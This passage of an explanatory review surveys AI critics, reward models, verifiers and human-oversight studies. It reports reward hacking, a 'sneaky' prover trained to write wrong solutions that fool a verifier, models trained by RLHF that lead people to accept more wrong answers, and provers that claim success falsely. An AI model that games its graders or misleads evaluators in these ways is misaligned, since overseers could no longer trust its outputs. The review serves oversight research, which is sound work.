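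They left using the verifier as a reward in reinforcement learning to future work. In March 2025, *Crossing the Reward Bridge* took this step in subjects beyond mathematics and code. Its verifiers compare each answer with a known correct one, and the reward comes from their confidence. The researchers trained these verifiers without written rationales. A verifier that is given the correct answer presumably needs less reasoning to reach a verdict.

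### A critique in front of the score

Most requests to a chatbot have no single right answer. Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, applied the same idea to general preferences. An ordinary reward model computes a score $r(x, y)$ from a request $x$ and an answer $y$. A Critique-out-Loud model first writes a critique $\hat{c}$ and then computes

$$\hat{R} = r(x, y, \hat{c})$$

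A small extra layer on top of the language model, called the reward head, produces this number. The researchers, who were mostly at the software company Databricks, trained the model in three steps. It first learned to write critiques by imitating those of a much larger model, Llama-3.1-405B. The researchers then had it criticise all the training answers itself and replaced the larger model's critiques with these. Finally, they trained the reward head on the new critiques while the model continued to practise writing them. This last step minimises

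$$-\log \sigma(\hat{R}^{+} - \hat{R}^{-}) + \lambda \times (\text{error in writing critiques})$$

where $\hat{R}^{+}$ and $\hat{R}^{-}$ are the scores of the better and worse answers, and σ turns the gap between them into a probability with the same formula that RLHF uses for human choices. If the better answer leads by 1, the first term is 0.31, and if it trails by 1, the term is 1.31. The constant λ sets how much the writing counts. Ankner and colleagues trained the reward head on the model's own critiques because the larger model's would not be available later. They found this step essential.

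On RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of answers with one answer in each pair marked as better, critiques raised accuracy by 4.65 percentage points for an 8-billion-parameter reward model and by 5.84 points for a 70-billion-parameter one. The smaller model with critiques beat the larger one without them on chat and safety questions. Critiques helped less when the reward models chose the best of 16 answers to open-ended requests. There, critiques raised the win rate of the chosen answers by 1.84 points for the smaller model and 0.89 points for the larger one.

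Ankner and colleagues wrote that the training critiques would ideally have come from people, but Llama-3.1-405B wrote them. It also chose the better answer in each training pair and judged the best-of-16 test, so a reward model could do well on that test by learning Llama's preferences. RewardBench has its own labels, which makes the result on it stronger evidence. No person used a critique to judge an answer in either test, because the critiques were written for the reward head.

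### Principles that the model writes for itself

In April 2025, DeepSeek and Tsinghua University published a reward model that writes its own criteria. The model, described in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), reads a request and one or more answers and writes principles for judging them. It then critiques each answer against those principles and gives it a whole-number score from 1 to 10. Unlike Constitutional AI, which used a fixed list of principles that people wrote in advance, this model writes new principles for every request.

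Not all principles help. When GPT-4o wrote its own principles for a difficult set of chat questions, its accuracy hardly changed, from 76.1% to 75.9%. It reached 77.8% when it used only the principles that had led to correct scores. Selecting those principles required knowing the right choices, so the test shows how much good principles could add, but not how a model would find them.

Liu and colleagues therefore trained the model to write better ones. They started with Google's Gemma-2-27B and first fine-tuned it on sampled judgments that matched known labels. Then they used reinforcement learning with a very simple reward:

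$$\text{reward} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer labelled best gets the highest score} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For a single answer, the score has to equal the label. The reward does not depend on the text of the critique, so a correct ranking earns the same reward whether the reasons for it are good or bad. The researchers saw how this can go wrong while producing examples for the first stage, when a model told in advance which answer was best sometimes took shortcuts in its critique, especially on reasoning tasks.

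When the finished model judges answers, it can score each one several times and add up the scores. If answer A gets 7, 8 and 6, and answer B gets 7, 7 and 6, the first round is a tie, but A wins by 21 to 20 overall. Each round can use different principles, so the total reflects more points of view. A second reward model was trained to predict which judgments were correct, and only the half it rated highest were counted.

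The table shows how often several models picked the best answer. The first column averages four benchmarks, and the second covers only the one whose tasks have checkable answers.

| Reward model | Average of four benchmarks (%) | Checkable tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model, no text | 68.6 | 66.7 |
| Critique-out-Loud, rebuilt by Liu and colleagues | 68.7 | 62.4 |
| GPT-4o | 71.3 | 57.6 |
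| DeepSeek's model, one judgment | 69.9 | 59.8 |
| DeepSeek's model, 32 judgments | 71.0 | 60.4 |
| DeepSeek's model, best 16 of 32 judgments | 72.8 | 63.2 |

DeepSeek's model had the best average, but it needed 32 judgments and a second reward model to reach it. Without principles, its single-judgment average fell from 69.9% to 67.5%. On checkable tasks, the ordinary reward model that wrote nothing still scored higher. This shows that writing a critique doesn't always make a score more accurate, though it doesn't contradict the results of Zhang and colleagues, who trained their verifier specifically on correctness.

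Repeated judgments also showed how much a score depended on its critique. Using eight judgments instead of one raised the average by 2.7 points for DeepSeek's model, but by only 0.3 points for the rebuilt Critique-out-Loud model. Liu and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the rebuilt model's scores, which barely changed between attempts even though its critiques changed a lot. Its reward head may have relied mostly on the answer itself. Liu and colleagues built this version on their own data, so the original may have behaved differently.

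A program extracts the scores from DeepSeek's critiques, and the second reward model takes the text as input. Liu and colleagues presented the method as a way to make human oversight more efficient. They wrote that they do not aim "to diminish human oversight" and that people should stay involved. Their experiments measured agreement with existing labels and did not test whether the critiques helped anyone judge an answer. They left training another model on the scores to future work.

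*EnGRICH* (2026), a method that uses human critiques to improve generative reward models, comes with a test of the critiques as well as the verdicts. The test uses pairs of answers from a dataset called HelpSteer3, which includes written feedback from people. GPT-5.5 turns the feedback on each pair into a checklist. It then extracts the claims from a model's critique and matches them with the checklist, one to one. The score is

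$$F_1 = \frac{2M}{a + h}$$

where $M$ measures how much matches, $a$ is the number of claims in the critique, and $h$ is the number of items on the checklist. If the critique makes four claims, the checklist has five items and three match fully, the score is 6/9, or 0.67. A model that picks the right answer for reasons nobody gave would score badly. This ties the critique back to human judgment, although GPT-5.5 decides what counts as a match.

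### Rewarding a critic for the repair

A critique can also earn a reward by leading to a better answer. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes CTRL, a method from the University of Hong Kong and ByteDance that trains a critic this way. The critic receives a programming problem and a first attempt at a solution, then writes an analysis, suggestions and a verdict. Another model, which does not change during training, uses the critique to rewrite the program. The critic's reward is 1 if the new program passes all the automatic tests and 0 otherwise.

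A critic can get this reward by luck, since the rewriting model might have fixed the program anyway. Xie and colleagues therefore sample a group of critiques of the same program and compare them:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward for one critique, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one of four critiques leads to a working program, that critique's value is +1.73 and the others are −0.58 each. If all four succeed or all four fail, every value is zero and the critic learns nothing from that program.

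Before this stage, the researchers fine-tuned the critic on critiques written by a model that could see the test results. For example, when a program had failed completely, the model's instructions suggested starting from scratch. The researchers removed the test results from the training examples, so the critic had to work from the program alone. This fine-tuning made the critic much better at telling correct programs from wrong ones, but hardly improved the rewritten programs.

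The critic and the rewriting model came from the same open model, Qwen2.5-Coder. The table shows the percentage of solutions that passed all tests on CodeContests, a set of difficult competition problems.

| Critic | Qwen writes, one round | Qwen writes, five rounds | GPT-4o writes, one round | GPT-4o writes, five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first attempt) | 7.88 | – | 20.61 | – |
| Untrained Qwen | 8.36 | 9.21 | 20.24 | 19.52 |
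| GPT-4o | 10.67 | 12.48 | 20.97 | 20.61 |
| CTRL | 11.76 | 16.24 | 23.03 | 25.45 |

The trained critic more than doubled Qwen's pass rate over five rounds. Part of the improvement came from leaving correct programs alone, which models had found hard in the 2023 self-correction studies. If a share $a$ of programs is correct, the share after one round is

$$a' = a k + (1 - a) f$$

where $k$ is the chance that a correct program stays correct and $f$ is the chance that a wrong one gets fixed. By the published figures, a round with the untrained critic spoiled about 23% of Qwen's correct programs and fixed 2.5% of the wrong ones. A round with the trained critic spoiled about 11% and fixed 5.1%. If these rates stayed the same in every round, the pass rate would eventually settle at $f/(1 - k + f)$, which is about 10% with the untrained critic and 32% with the trained one. The trained critic's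 16.24% after five rounds was lower than the constant rates would predict, presumably because the easiest errors went first.

Results were weaker on other tests. On LiveCodeBench, a set of more recent problems, GPT-4o's programs improved more with critiques from the untrained Qwen than with those from the trained critic (35.36% against 33.39% after one round). When Qwen did the rewriting there, the trained critic's critiques led to the largest share of correct programs, but 16.61% of all programs ran out of time, up from 10.54% for first attempts.

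Xie and colleagues describe the critic's help for the stronger GPT-4o as evidence for scalable oversight. Their result shows that a weaker critic can improve a stronger model's work, but GPT-4o reads the critique, and the method trains the critic, in their words, "without human supervision". They did not measure whether people would judge programs more accurately with the critic's help. Their method is closer to self-correction under the distinction that McAleese and colleagues drew.

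The reward also favours different critiques from the ones that raters preferred in CriticGPT's training. Because it depends on automatic tests instead of raters' judgement, a critic gains nothing from a comment that merely sounds convincing. But the reward doesn't require the comment to be true or clear to a person. Advice to use a completely different algorithm might earn the full reward without identifying the bug. The critic did push for bigger changes. Programs rewritten with its critiques had an average similarity to the originals of 0.313, compared with 0.482 when the model criticised itself.

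### Learning to solve by learning to criticise

*Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025) trains models to write critiques in order to make them better at solving problems, without turning the critiques into a score. The model is given a question and a possibly flawed solution, and learns to reproduce GPT-4o's critique of the solution, whereas in ordinary fine-tuning it would learn to reproduce correct solutions. Across six mathematics benchmarks, these models beat ordinary fine-tuning by 4–10%. They also matched a model trained by reinforcement learning with 140 times as much computing power.

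The model is trained on critiques written by GPT-4o, and it then gives better answers on mathematics tests. No person reads the critiques or the answers, and the main results measure problem-solving rather than human judgment. The method is therefore further from the original purpose of critics than CTRL, whose finished model still writes critiques for a person or another system to use.

Zhang and colleagues had already found something similar when they trained one model both to solve problems and to check solutions. Practice at either task improved its performance on the other, though too much practice at solving made its checking worse. The benefits were larger on word puzzles, where a program had written correct checks for training, than on mathematics, where the model-written checks could contain errors.

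### Solutions that a weaker model can check

In July 2024, three weeks after announcing CriticGPT, OpenAI published a study that did measure people's judgments, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a strong model, the prover, to write solutions that a much weaker model, the verifier, could check, and then tested whether people could check them too. They did not use written critiques.

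OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) showed why training models to write clear solutions might be necessary. A model trained on grade-school mathematics and rewarded only for correct answers solved more problems, but its solutions became harder to follow. It began solving each problem in several different ways, and late in training much of its text was unintelligible, although the answers were still right. People with little time to check these solutions made nearly twice as many errors as they did on solutions from a less heavily trained model.

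The game has two goals. Completeness means the prover writes correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means the verifier rejects every wrong solution that an equally capable prover could write. Kirchner and colleagues proved that, in an idealised version of the game, both goals are met exactly when neither player can do better by changing strategy, given that the verifier moves first. Real language models do not meet the proof's assumptions.

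In practice, the game alternates between training the verifier and training the prover. The verifier learns to give correct solutions higher scores than wrong ones. The prover then gets one of two roles. In the helpful role it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role it should write wrong ones that do. Its reward depends on $V'$, the verifier's score minus the average score for that batch of solutions:

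$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \leq 0 \end{cases}$$

Suppose the verifier's average score is 0.5 and it gives a correct solution 1.3. The helpful prover gets 0.8 for that solution, but the sneaky prover would get −0.8. A correct solution that scores only 0.4 earns the helpful prover −1, so a correct solution is still penalized if the verifier's score is too low. The sneaky prover's tricks go into the verifier's training data for the next round, so the sneaky prover has to find new ones.

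The wrong solutions became subtler. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly worked out that Shawna is 9, then wrote that five times 9 is 36. By the third round, it wrote that Shawna is 3 × 5 = 15 and her father is 75. This arithmetic is correct, so a reader has to go back to the question to catch the error.

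In the main human test, 75 contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution, without a calculator or scratch paper. Each contractor saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions and got no feedback on their performance. The researchers removed four people whose judgments were no better than chance, and collected 15,983 judgments in all. As the game went on, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, they did as well on its solutions as on those from the starting model, which had learned from human-written mathematics, even though the prover now solved more problems.

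The contractors' accuracy recovered to its starting level but did not clearly exceed it. OpenAI reported that the prover improved only about half as much as it did when trained on correctness alone, a loss researchers call the legibility tax. The time limit matters because nearly anyone could check a grade-school problem with a few minutes and a pencil. The experiment shows that training can keep solutions readable for people in a hurry, on a subject they could understand without a model's help.

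Evidence about the sneaky prover is weaker. Contractors' accuracy on its solutions fell over the rounds, but this was a pilot with ten people who had one minute per solution. They judged the rounds in order over a month, so the researchers suspect that practice or fatigue affected the results. In the same pilot, people's accuracy did not change significantly in a version of the game where the prover had no roles and was rewarded only for convincing the verifier.

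The result also depended on the verifier's size. The game worked when the verifier had about one-thousandth of the prover's pre-training compute, or somewhat more. At one ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the prover wrote repetitive nonsense. When the two were equally large, the verifier did not become harder to fool, and the solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that better settings would have fixed both cases, but they suspected that a verifier can be too weak for checking to be possible at all. Such a limit would be a problem for scalable oversight if future models surpass people by a similar margin.

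The method is better suited to training models than to helping human raters. OpenAI considered its lower reliance on human judgments of what is easy to read an advantage, and hoped it would help align future systems "without direct human oversight". However, the verifier needs known answers to learn from, and the researchers tested only one set of problems. They also thought the sneaky prover could help train critics by planting flaws in answers, a task McAleese and colleagues had suggested giving to models.

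Kirchner and colleagues (2024) proposed avoiding the legibility tax by letting one model solve the problem by any method and training another to rewrite the solution clearly. Kim and Lee (2026) took this approach in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They first trained a solver only to be correct, then left it unchanged and trained a "translator" to put its solutions into a form that can be checked. The intended checkers are less capable AI systems, which stood in for people in the 2024 study.

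## 2025–2026: critics in the training of released models

Zhang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues had built models that judge answers in writing, but both teams left training another model on those judgments to future work. In 2025 two Chinese companies reported using written judgments to train models they released. Moonshot AI reported this in July for Kimi K2, a general assistant, and DeepSeek in November for DeepSeekMath-V2, which writes mathematical proofs.

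Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. Maths problems with numerical answers and programs with automatic tests provide one, but proofs and research reports don't. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, argues that being able to check solutions to a task amounts to being able to train on it. He says training is easiest when everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, and the results track quality closely and rank solutions by how good they are. A model that criticises essays is fast, and a developer can run thousands of copies, but it is much harder to establish that its verdicts track quality.

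### Scoring answers against a rubric

Giving a model a rubric, a list of criteria for judging an answer, can make its verdicts more reliable. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rubrics as Rewards* at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. They collected about 20,000 prompts each in medicine and science. For each prompt, an OpenAI model read a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria, each labelled Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, then wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini judged them to produce the reward.

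In one version, the judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and a program computes

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. The weight $w_j$ is 1.0 for Essential, 0.9 for Pitfall, 0.7 for Important and 0.3 for Optional. An answer earns the Pitfall weight by avoiding the mistake.

Suppose a rubric has one criterion of each kind, so the weights add up to 2.9. An answer that includes the essential fact and avoids the pitfall but leaves out the other two points scores 1.9/2.9, or 0.66. So does an answer that misses only the essential fact. Gunjal and colleagues found that fixed weights like these can be brittle, and they got better results by giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10.

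Models trained this way scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench than models whose judge gave a mark without a rubric. HealthBench consists of 5,000 clinical conversations, with grading criteria written by physicians. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and this test, so part of the gain may come from learning to write answers that this judge scores highly. The gain was up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test that doesn't depend on a judge's assessment.

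In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others, which let them compare model-written rubrics with those written by physicians.

| Training method | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, no reward | 20.4 |
| Judge gives a mark, no rubric | 23.9 |
| Judge gives a mark after seeing a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubric from a model that saw no reference answer | 32.0 |
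| Rubric from a model that saw a reference answer | 35.9 |
| Rubric from people | 34.8 |

A model given a reference answer wrote rubrics about as useful as those written by people. Giving a judge either a rubric or a reference answer raised its score by about 8 points, and giving it both raised the score by 12. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method significantly beat the judge with a reference answer, but the margin in their table is only 0.3 points. They also found that using the same list of criteria for every prompt worked poorly because it missed what each question required.

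To test the judges, the researchers used a method close to planting flaws. They took about 3,000 prompts with answers that medical practitioners had approved and made a damaged copy of each answer. Judges with a rubric preferred the undamaged answer more often than judges without one, and the smallest judges improved most. OpenAI had used damaged answers to test whether people judged better with a critic's help, whereas these judges were models.

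### Kimi K2 as its own critic

Moonshot used rubrics for K2, and K2 itself was the judge. The release post on the website of Kimi describes this as a "self-judging mechanism where the model acts as its own critic". *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (Bai, Bao and colleagues, 2025) gives the procedure:

1. Moonshot first fine-tunes K2 on public and in-house preference data, so that it can act as a competent judge.
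2. K2 writes several answers to a general request.
3. K2 compares the answers in pairs against a set of rubrics and ranks them.
4. Training makes the better answers more likely.
5. K2 also attempts tasks with checkable answers, and Moonshot uses those attempts to keep updating the critic.

The last step is meant to keep the critic accurate, since nothing outside the model confirms its judgment of an essay. Moonshot assumes that a critic trained on mathematics and code will also judge writing better. The company says the whole framework improved creative writing, complex reasoning and the model's understanding of what users want.

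The rubrics that apply to every conversation call for a clear and relevant answer, a natural flow, and an objective tone without flattery. Two stricter rules forbid opening with a compliment such as "Good question!" or including any sentence that explains why the answer is good. Moonshot's data team also wrote rubrics for particular settings, which may make up for the weakness Gunjal and colleagues found in generic lists. K2 can weigh most of these criteria against its own priors.

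The report also acknowledges that K2 may overstate its certainty when a question is ambiguous, a side effect of rules that penalise hedges such as "I might be wrong" and reward a single decisive answer. Hurried human raters share this bias, but K2's comes from written rules, so Moonshot could identify it by reading its rubric. Moonshot suggests that later versions might treat uncertainty more carefully.

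The training objective shows how far such a bias could spread. For each answer $y$ to a request $x$, training tries to minimise

$$\left(r(x,y) - \bar{r}(x) - \tau \log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\right)^2$$

where $r$ is the reward, $\bar{r}$ is the average reward of the sampled answers, $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives the answer, and $\tau$ limits how far the model moves. The expression is zero when the answer's probability has grown by a factor of $e^{(r - \bar{r})/\tau}$. The odds between two answers therefore change by a factor of $e^{\text{gap}/\tau}$, the same form as in RLHF. Each round starts from the previous round's model, so the changes compound. As an invented example, let $\tau$ be 1 and let a confident answer lead a hedged one by 0.5. One round multiplies the odds in its favour by 1.65, and ten rounds multiply them by about 148.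 Real training only approximates this, and the critic also changes between rounds.

On 17 July 2025, K2 ranked fifth overall and first among open models on the LMSYS Arena, where users choose between answers without knowing which model wrote them. The ranking was based on over 3,000 votes. In a separate test with a model as judge, K2 won 85.0% of its creative-writing comparisons, while the other models in the report's table won between 54.6% and 72.8%. Both results measure the finished model, so they don't show how much self-judging contributed to its performance.

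K2's training also used other automated graders, including a model that looks for factual claims unsupported by the supplied text. Its verdicts also served as a reward. K2 scored 88.5 on FACTS Grounding, a test of whether answers stick to the documents provided, compared with 68.3 for DeepSeek-V3 and 86.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Moonshot had modelled the grader on that test's framework, which probably raised K2's score.

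### DeepSeek's verifier and the model that checks it

A model can reach the right number through bad logic, and many proofs don't end in a number at all. Models that had trained only on final answers often declared proofs valid despite obvious flaws. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe a training loop that judges the reasoning itself:

1. **Human grades.** The researchers collected 17,503 problems from competition archives and had a model write proofs. Mathematical experts scored a sample as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound, with small errors or gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed).
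2. **A verifier.** This model lists the problems it finds in a proof and then gives a score $s'$. Its reward is $1 - |s' - s|$, where $s$ is the expert's score.
3. **A meta-verifier.** Experts also graded the verifier's analyses, and a further model learned to grade them in the same way.
4. **A prover.** This model learns to write proofs, with the verifier's score as its reward.
5. **Harder cases.** As the prover improves, its mistakes become harder to spot, and its new proofs become training data for the verifier.

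The meta-verifier closes a gap that DeepSeek's general reward model had left open, since a right score had earned the full reward even with invented reasons. The researchers therefore multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade:

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

The verifier now gets no reward for an accurate score with a worthless explanation. The average grade of its analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed just as accurate. But the meta-verifier that supplied the reward also gave these grades. The rise shows that the verifier learned to satisfy the meta-verifier, which is weaker evidence of better analyses than a new round of expert grading would be.

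### Grading the grader, in 2022 and 2025

OpenAI's 2022 model also judged critiques, but its helpfulness score measured whether a complaint was valid, not how serious it was. DeepSeek's meta-verifier checks both whether the reported problems exist and whether they justify the score, so a trivial complaint should no longer lead to a low score for a good proof.

The two projects also used their judges of critiques differently. In 2022 the judge's score helped a person choose among critiques, and the person could overrule it. In DeepSeek's version, the score is used directly in the reward. Shao and colleagues assume, as the earlier oversight research did, that reviewing a reported flaw is easier than finding one. Their paper doesn't cite OpenAI's critique studies, though, so any influence is undocumented.

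At one stage, DeepSeek's human graders used a critic in the way OpenAI had intended. Grading proofs took longer as the errors became subtler, so the researchers ran the verifier several times on each proof and gave its analyses to the graders. The graders then only had to review the reported problems. The researchers recognised that this was the meta-verifier's job and automated it. The verifier analyses each proof many times, and the meta-verifier votes on every analysis that reports a problem. If enough analyses with the lowest score survive the vote, the proof gets that score. If no reported problem survives, the proof gets a score of 1. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

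This procedure replaced human grading entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels "aligned well with expert judgments" in quality checks, but give no figure. They also didn't measure whether the verifier's analyses had made the experts' grading more accurate.

Repeated analysis makes subtle errors easier to catch, but it also produces more false complaints, which makes the meta-verifier necessary. If each analysis had a 5% chance of noticing a certain flaw, at least one of 64 independent analyses would notice it 96% of the time. But if each also had a 2% chance of inventing a flaw in a sound proof, about 73% of sound proofs would receive at least one false complaint. Independence is a generous assumption, because every analysis comes from the same model. If the verifier never recognises a certain kind of error, running it 64 times won't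 help.

### Paying a prover to admit its faults

At first the prover was a poor judge of its own work. When the researchers asked it to write and assess a proof in one response, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore made self-assessment part of the reward:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times \left(0.76\, s + 0.24 \times (1 - |s' - s|) \times R_{\text{meta}}\right)$$

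Here $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the score the prover gives itself, and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the meta-verifier's grade for the self-assessment. The table gives the reward when the format is right and $R_{\text{meta}} = 1$.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
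| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A prover that fails to solve a problem gets a reward of 0.24 if it admits the failure and 0 if it claims success. It gets the highest reward by finding and fixing the flaws before it answers. But the reward for honesty depends on the verifier's judgment. If the verifier misses a fatal flaw, a prover that reports the flaw gets 0.76 instead of 1.00. The formula therefore encourages the prover to overlook the same errors as the verifier, much as RLHF encourages a model to overlook the errors its raters miss.

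The finished prover can revise a proof until it gives itself full marks. On problems proposed for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), scores improved substantially as the researchers allowed more attempts, up to eight. The prover's own scores also identified its better proofs. DeepSeek's verifier graded the proofs, and the researchers did not compare these results with a version in which the model tried again without critiquing its work. *Reward Engine* (2026), a study of agents that use tools, cites earlier evidence that asking a model again can by itself account for gains credited to critique.

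For the hardest problems, the prover wrote 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 analyses before the first revision. In each round of revision, it paired each of the 64 best proofs with eight analyses and wrote a new proof from each of the 512 pairs. The search ran for up to 16 rounds and stopped early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Mathematical experts graded the top proof for each problem. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO, a gold-medal result, and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

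These grades are much stronger evidence than the verifier's own scores, because people judged the final proofs. They show that a model's criticism can be a useful training signal in a subject without automatic tests. Mathematics is a favourable case, however, because experts can usually agree on whether a proof is valid, so the first verifier had good labels to learn from.

### OpenAI's reported "universal verifier"

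The evidence about OpenAI's models comes mostly from press reports and interviews. In the summer of 2025, The Information published accounts of GPT-5's development from people involved. According to The Decoder's summary of that reporting, *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely*, OpenAI relied increasingly on a "universal verifier" that automatically rates answers, even in subjective tasks such as creative writing. According to the article, OpenAI also used the verifier for an experimental model that had just reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

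OpenAI's researchers have confirmed part of this. Alexander Wei, who worked on the IMO model, wrote that long proofs are hard to verify and that progress on them required "going beyond the RL paradigm of clear-cut, verifiable rewards" (announcement copied in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*). His colleague Noam Brown mentioned "new experimental general-purpose techniques" but gave no technical detail, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems*. Sequoia Capital's summary of a podcast with the team, *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, describes reinforcement learning on hard-to-verify tasks without formal proof-checking software.

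These statements establish that OpenAI trained a model on tasks with no answer key. They would fit a model acting as grader well, but none of them describes the grader or uses the name "universal verifier". The official documents on released models don't settle whether a model did the grading either. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card and the 2026 card for *GPT-5.4 Thinking* state that the company trains its reasoning models through reinforcement learning, which would be true with almost any grader. OpenAI distinguishes the automated checks it uses when training models to write code from the reviewer it ships to programmers.

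The Decoder's account of the verifier doesn't mention the Superalignment team or its research. The prover-verifier games of 2024 may have influenced the verifier, since they share a name and a company, but this is an inference. The verifier in those games learned from known answers, which a grader for creative writing would not have. In an interview with Scientific American, the IMO researchers gave a different motive. Wei wanted methods that work outside mathematics, and Sheryl Hsu wanted the project to help OpenAI build artificial general intelligence and better models for users.

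### How models exploit automated graders

A model trained against a grader can learn to raise its score without doing the task better, which researchers call reward hacking. Moonshot wrote K2's ban on compliments and self-justification to prevent this. An answer that explains how well it has met the request could easily sway a judge working through a list of criteria. The ban suggests that Moonshot had seen such answers, although its report doesn't describe any incidents.

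Moonshot took a similar precaution for instruction following. A program can check whether a reply has the required length, but a model has to judge subtler requirements, and a reply might falsely claim to have met them. Moonshot's report describes an extra "hack-check" layer that looks for such claims. DeepSeek also put a warning in the prover's prompt: "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!" Neither report documents how often models exploited the graders or how well the defences worked.

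Research systems have since tried to detect the problem during training. In *AMARIS* (2026), a model reads individual answers from a training run and looks for signs such as flattery, padding, repeated refusals or answers stuffed with words from the rubric. The model must quote its evidence and state its confidence, then decide whether the rubric needs a "patch" to close a loophole or an "upgrade" to raise the standard.

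*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes work that adds rubrics even to mathematics problems with known answers, because a right-or-wrong reward accepts correct answers reached through spurious steps. It also cites a study where a mix of checkable rewards and rubric rewards worked better than either alone. K2's training also mixed the two, and used the checkable tasks to update the critic.

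*Reward Engine* tests and repairs the grader before any model can exploit it. Because model judges are sensitive to the order and presentation of answers, the method tests a reward against counterexamples, repairs it, and rechecks every repair against the cases collected so far. It then keeps the reward fixed while it is in use. K2's critic kept changing during training, which lets a critic adapt as the answers change. But scores from early and late in training may then mean different things, so a rising score is harder to interpret.

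## 2024–2026: tests of whether people judge better with AI critiques

Moonshot and DeepSeek could assess their critics by the quality of the models trained with them. To test whether a critic helps people, researchers instead have people judge answers with and without its help, then compare their verdicts with known correct ones. When OpenAI had raters pick the better of two answers, neither of its critics gave them a clear advantage. Researchers have since run several larger studies of human judges, though not all of them tested written critiques.

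### How often people misjudge answers without help

In September 2024, Wen and colleagues measured how often people misjudge a model's answers and whether RLHF makes this worse. They used two open models with 7 billion parameters. One answered two-option reading-comprehension questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The 35 hired evaluators, all native English speakers, had three minutes to decide which option was correct. The other model wrote programs, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each one, with the option to run the code and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

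The table gives the percentage of verdicts that were wrong and the percentage of wrong answers that people accepted as correct.

| Task and training reward | Wrong verdicts, before → after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from human judgments of similar arguments | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Reading, reward from general chatbot preferences | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
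| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

After RLHF, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' answers, but the answers were hardly more often correct. Evaluators' error rate on the reading questions was 58.5%, worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

In a pilot, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. The trained model then wrote incorrect programs that passed every test the evaluators thought of. Its code was also harder to read, which made the evaluators rely more on their tests. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so they did not put in less effort.

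The rise in evaluators' error rates after RLHF is uncertain because Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found bugs in the experimental code. The error rates before RLHF are probably more reliable, and they are high enough to show that hurried evaluators need help. But none of these evaluators had a critic. Wen and colleagues noted that Saunders and colleagues had tested their critic on subtle, misleading errors, but that most later research on AI help for evaluators had not tested such errors.

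### Judging a critique of a critique

If judging a critique is easier than judging the answer, as research on critics assumes, judging a critique of that critique may be easier still. A manager does something similar by assessing a subordinate's report without redoing the work. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested this idea with 32 university graduates in China. (Xueru Wen led this study, and Jiaxin Wen led the one on RLHF.)

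In the first experiment, people gave all the answers and wrote all the critiques. Some answered multiple-choice exam questions. Others saw two of these answers to the same question, wrote a critique comparing them and gave their own answer. At the next level, a person saw the two answers and two critiques of them, then answered the question. The experiment used five tests of 64 questions each, with a limit of 20 minutes per question.

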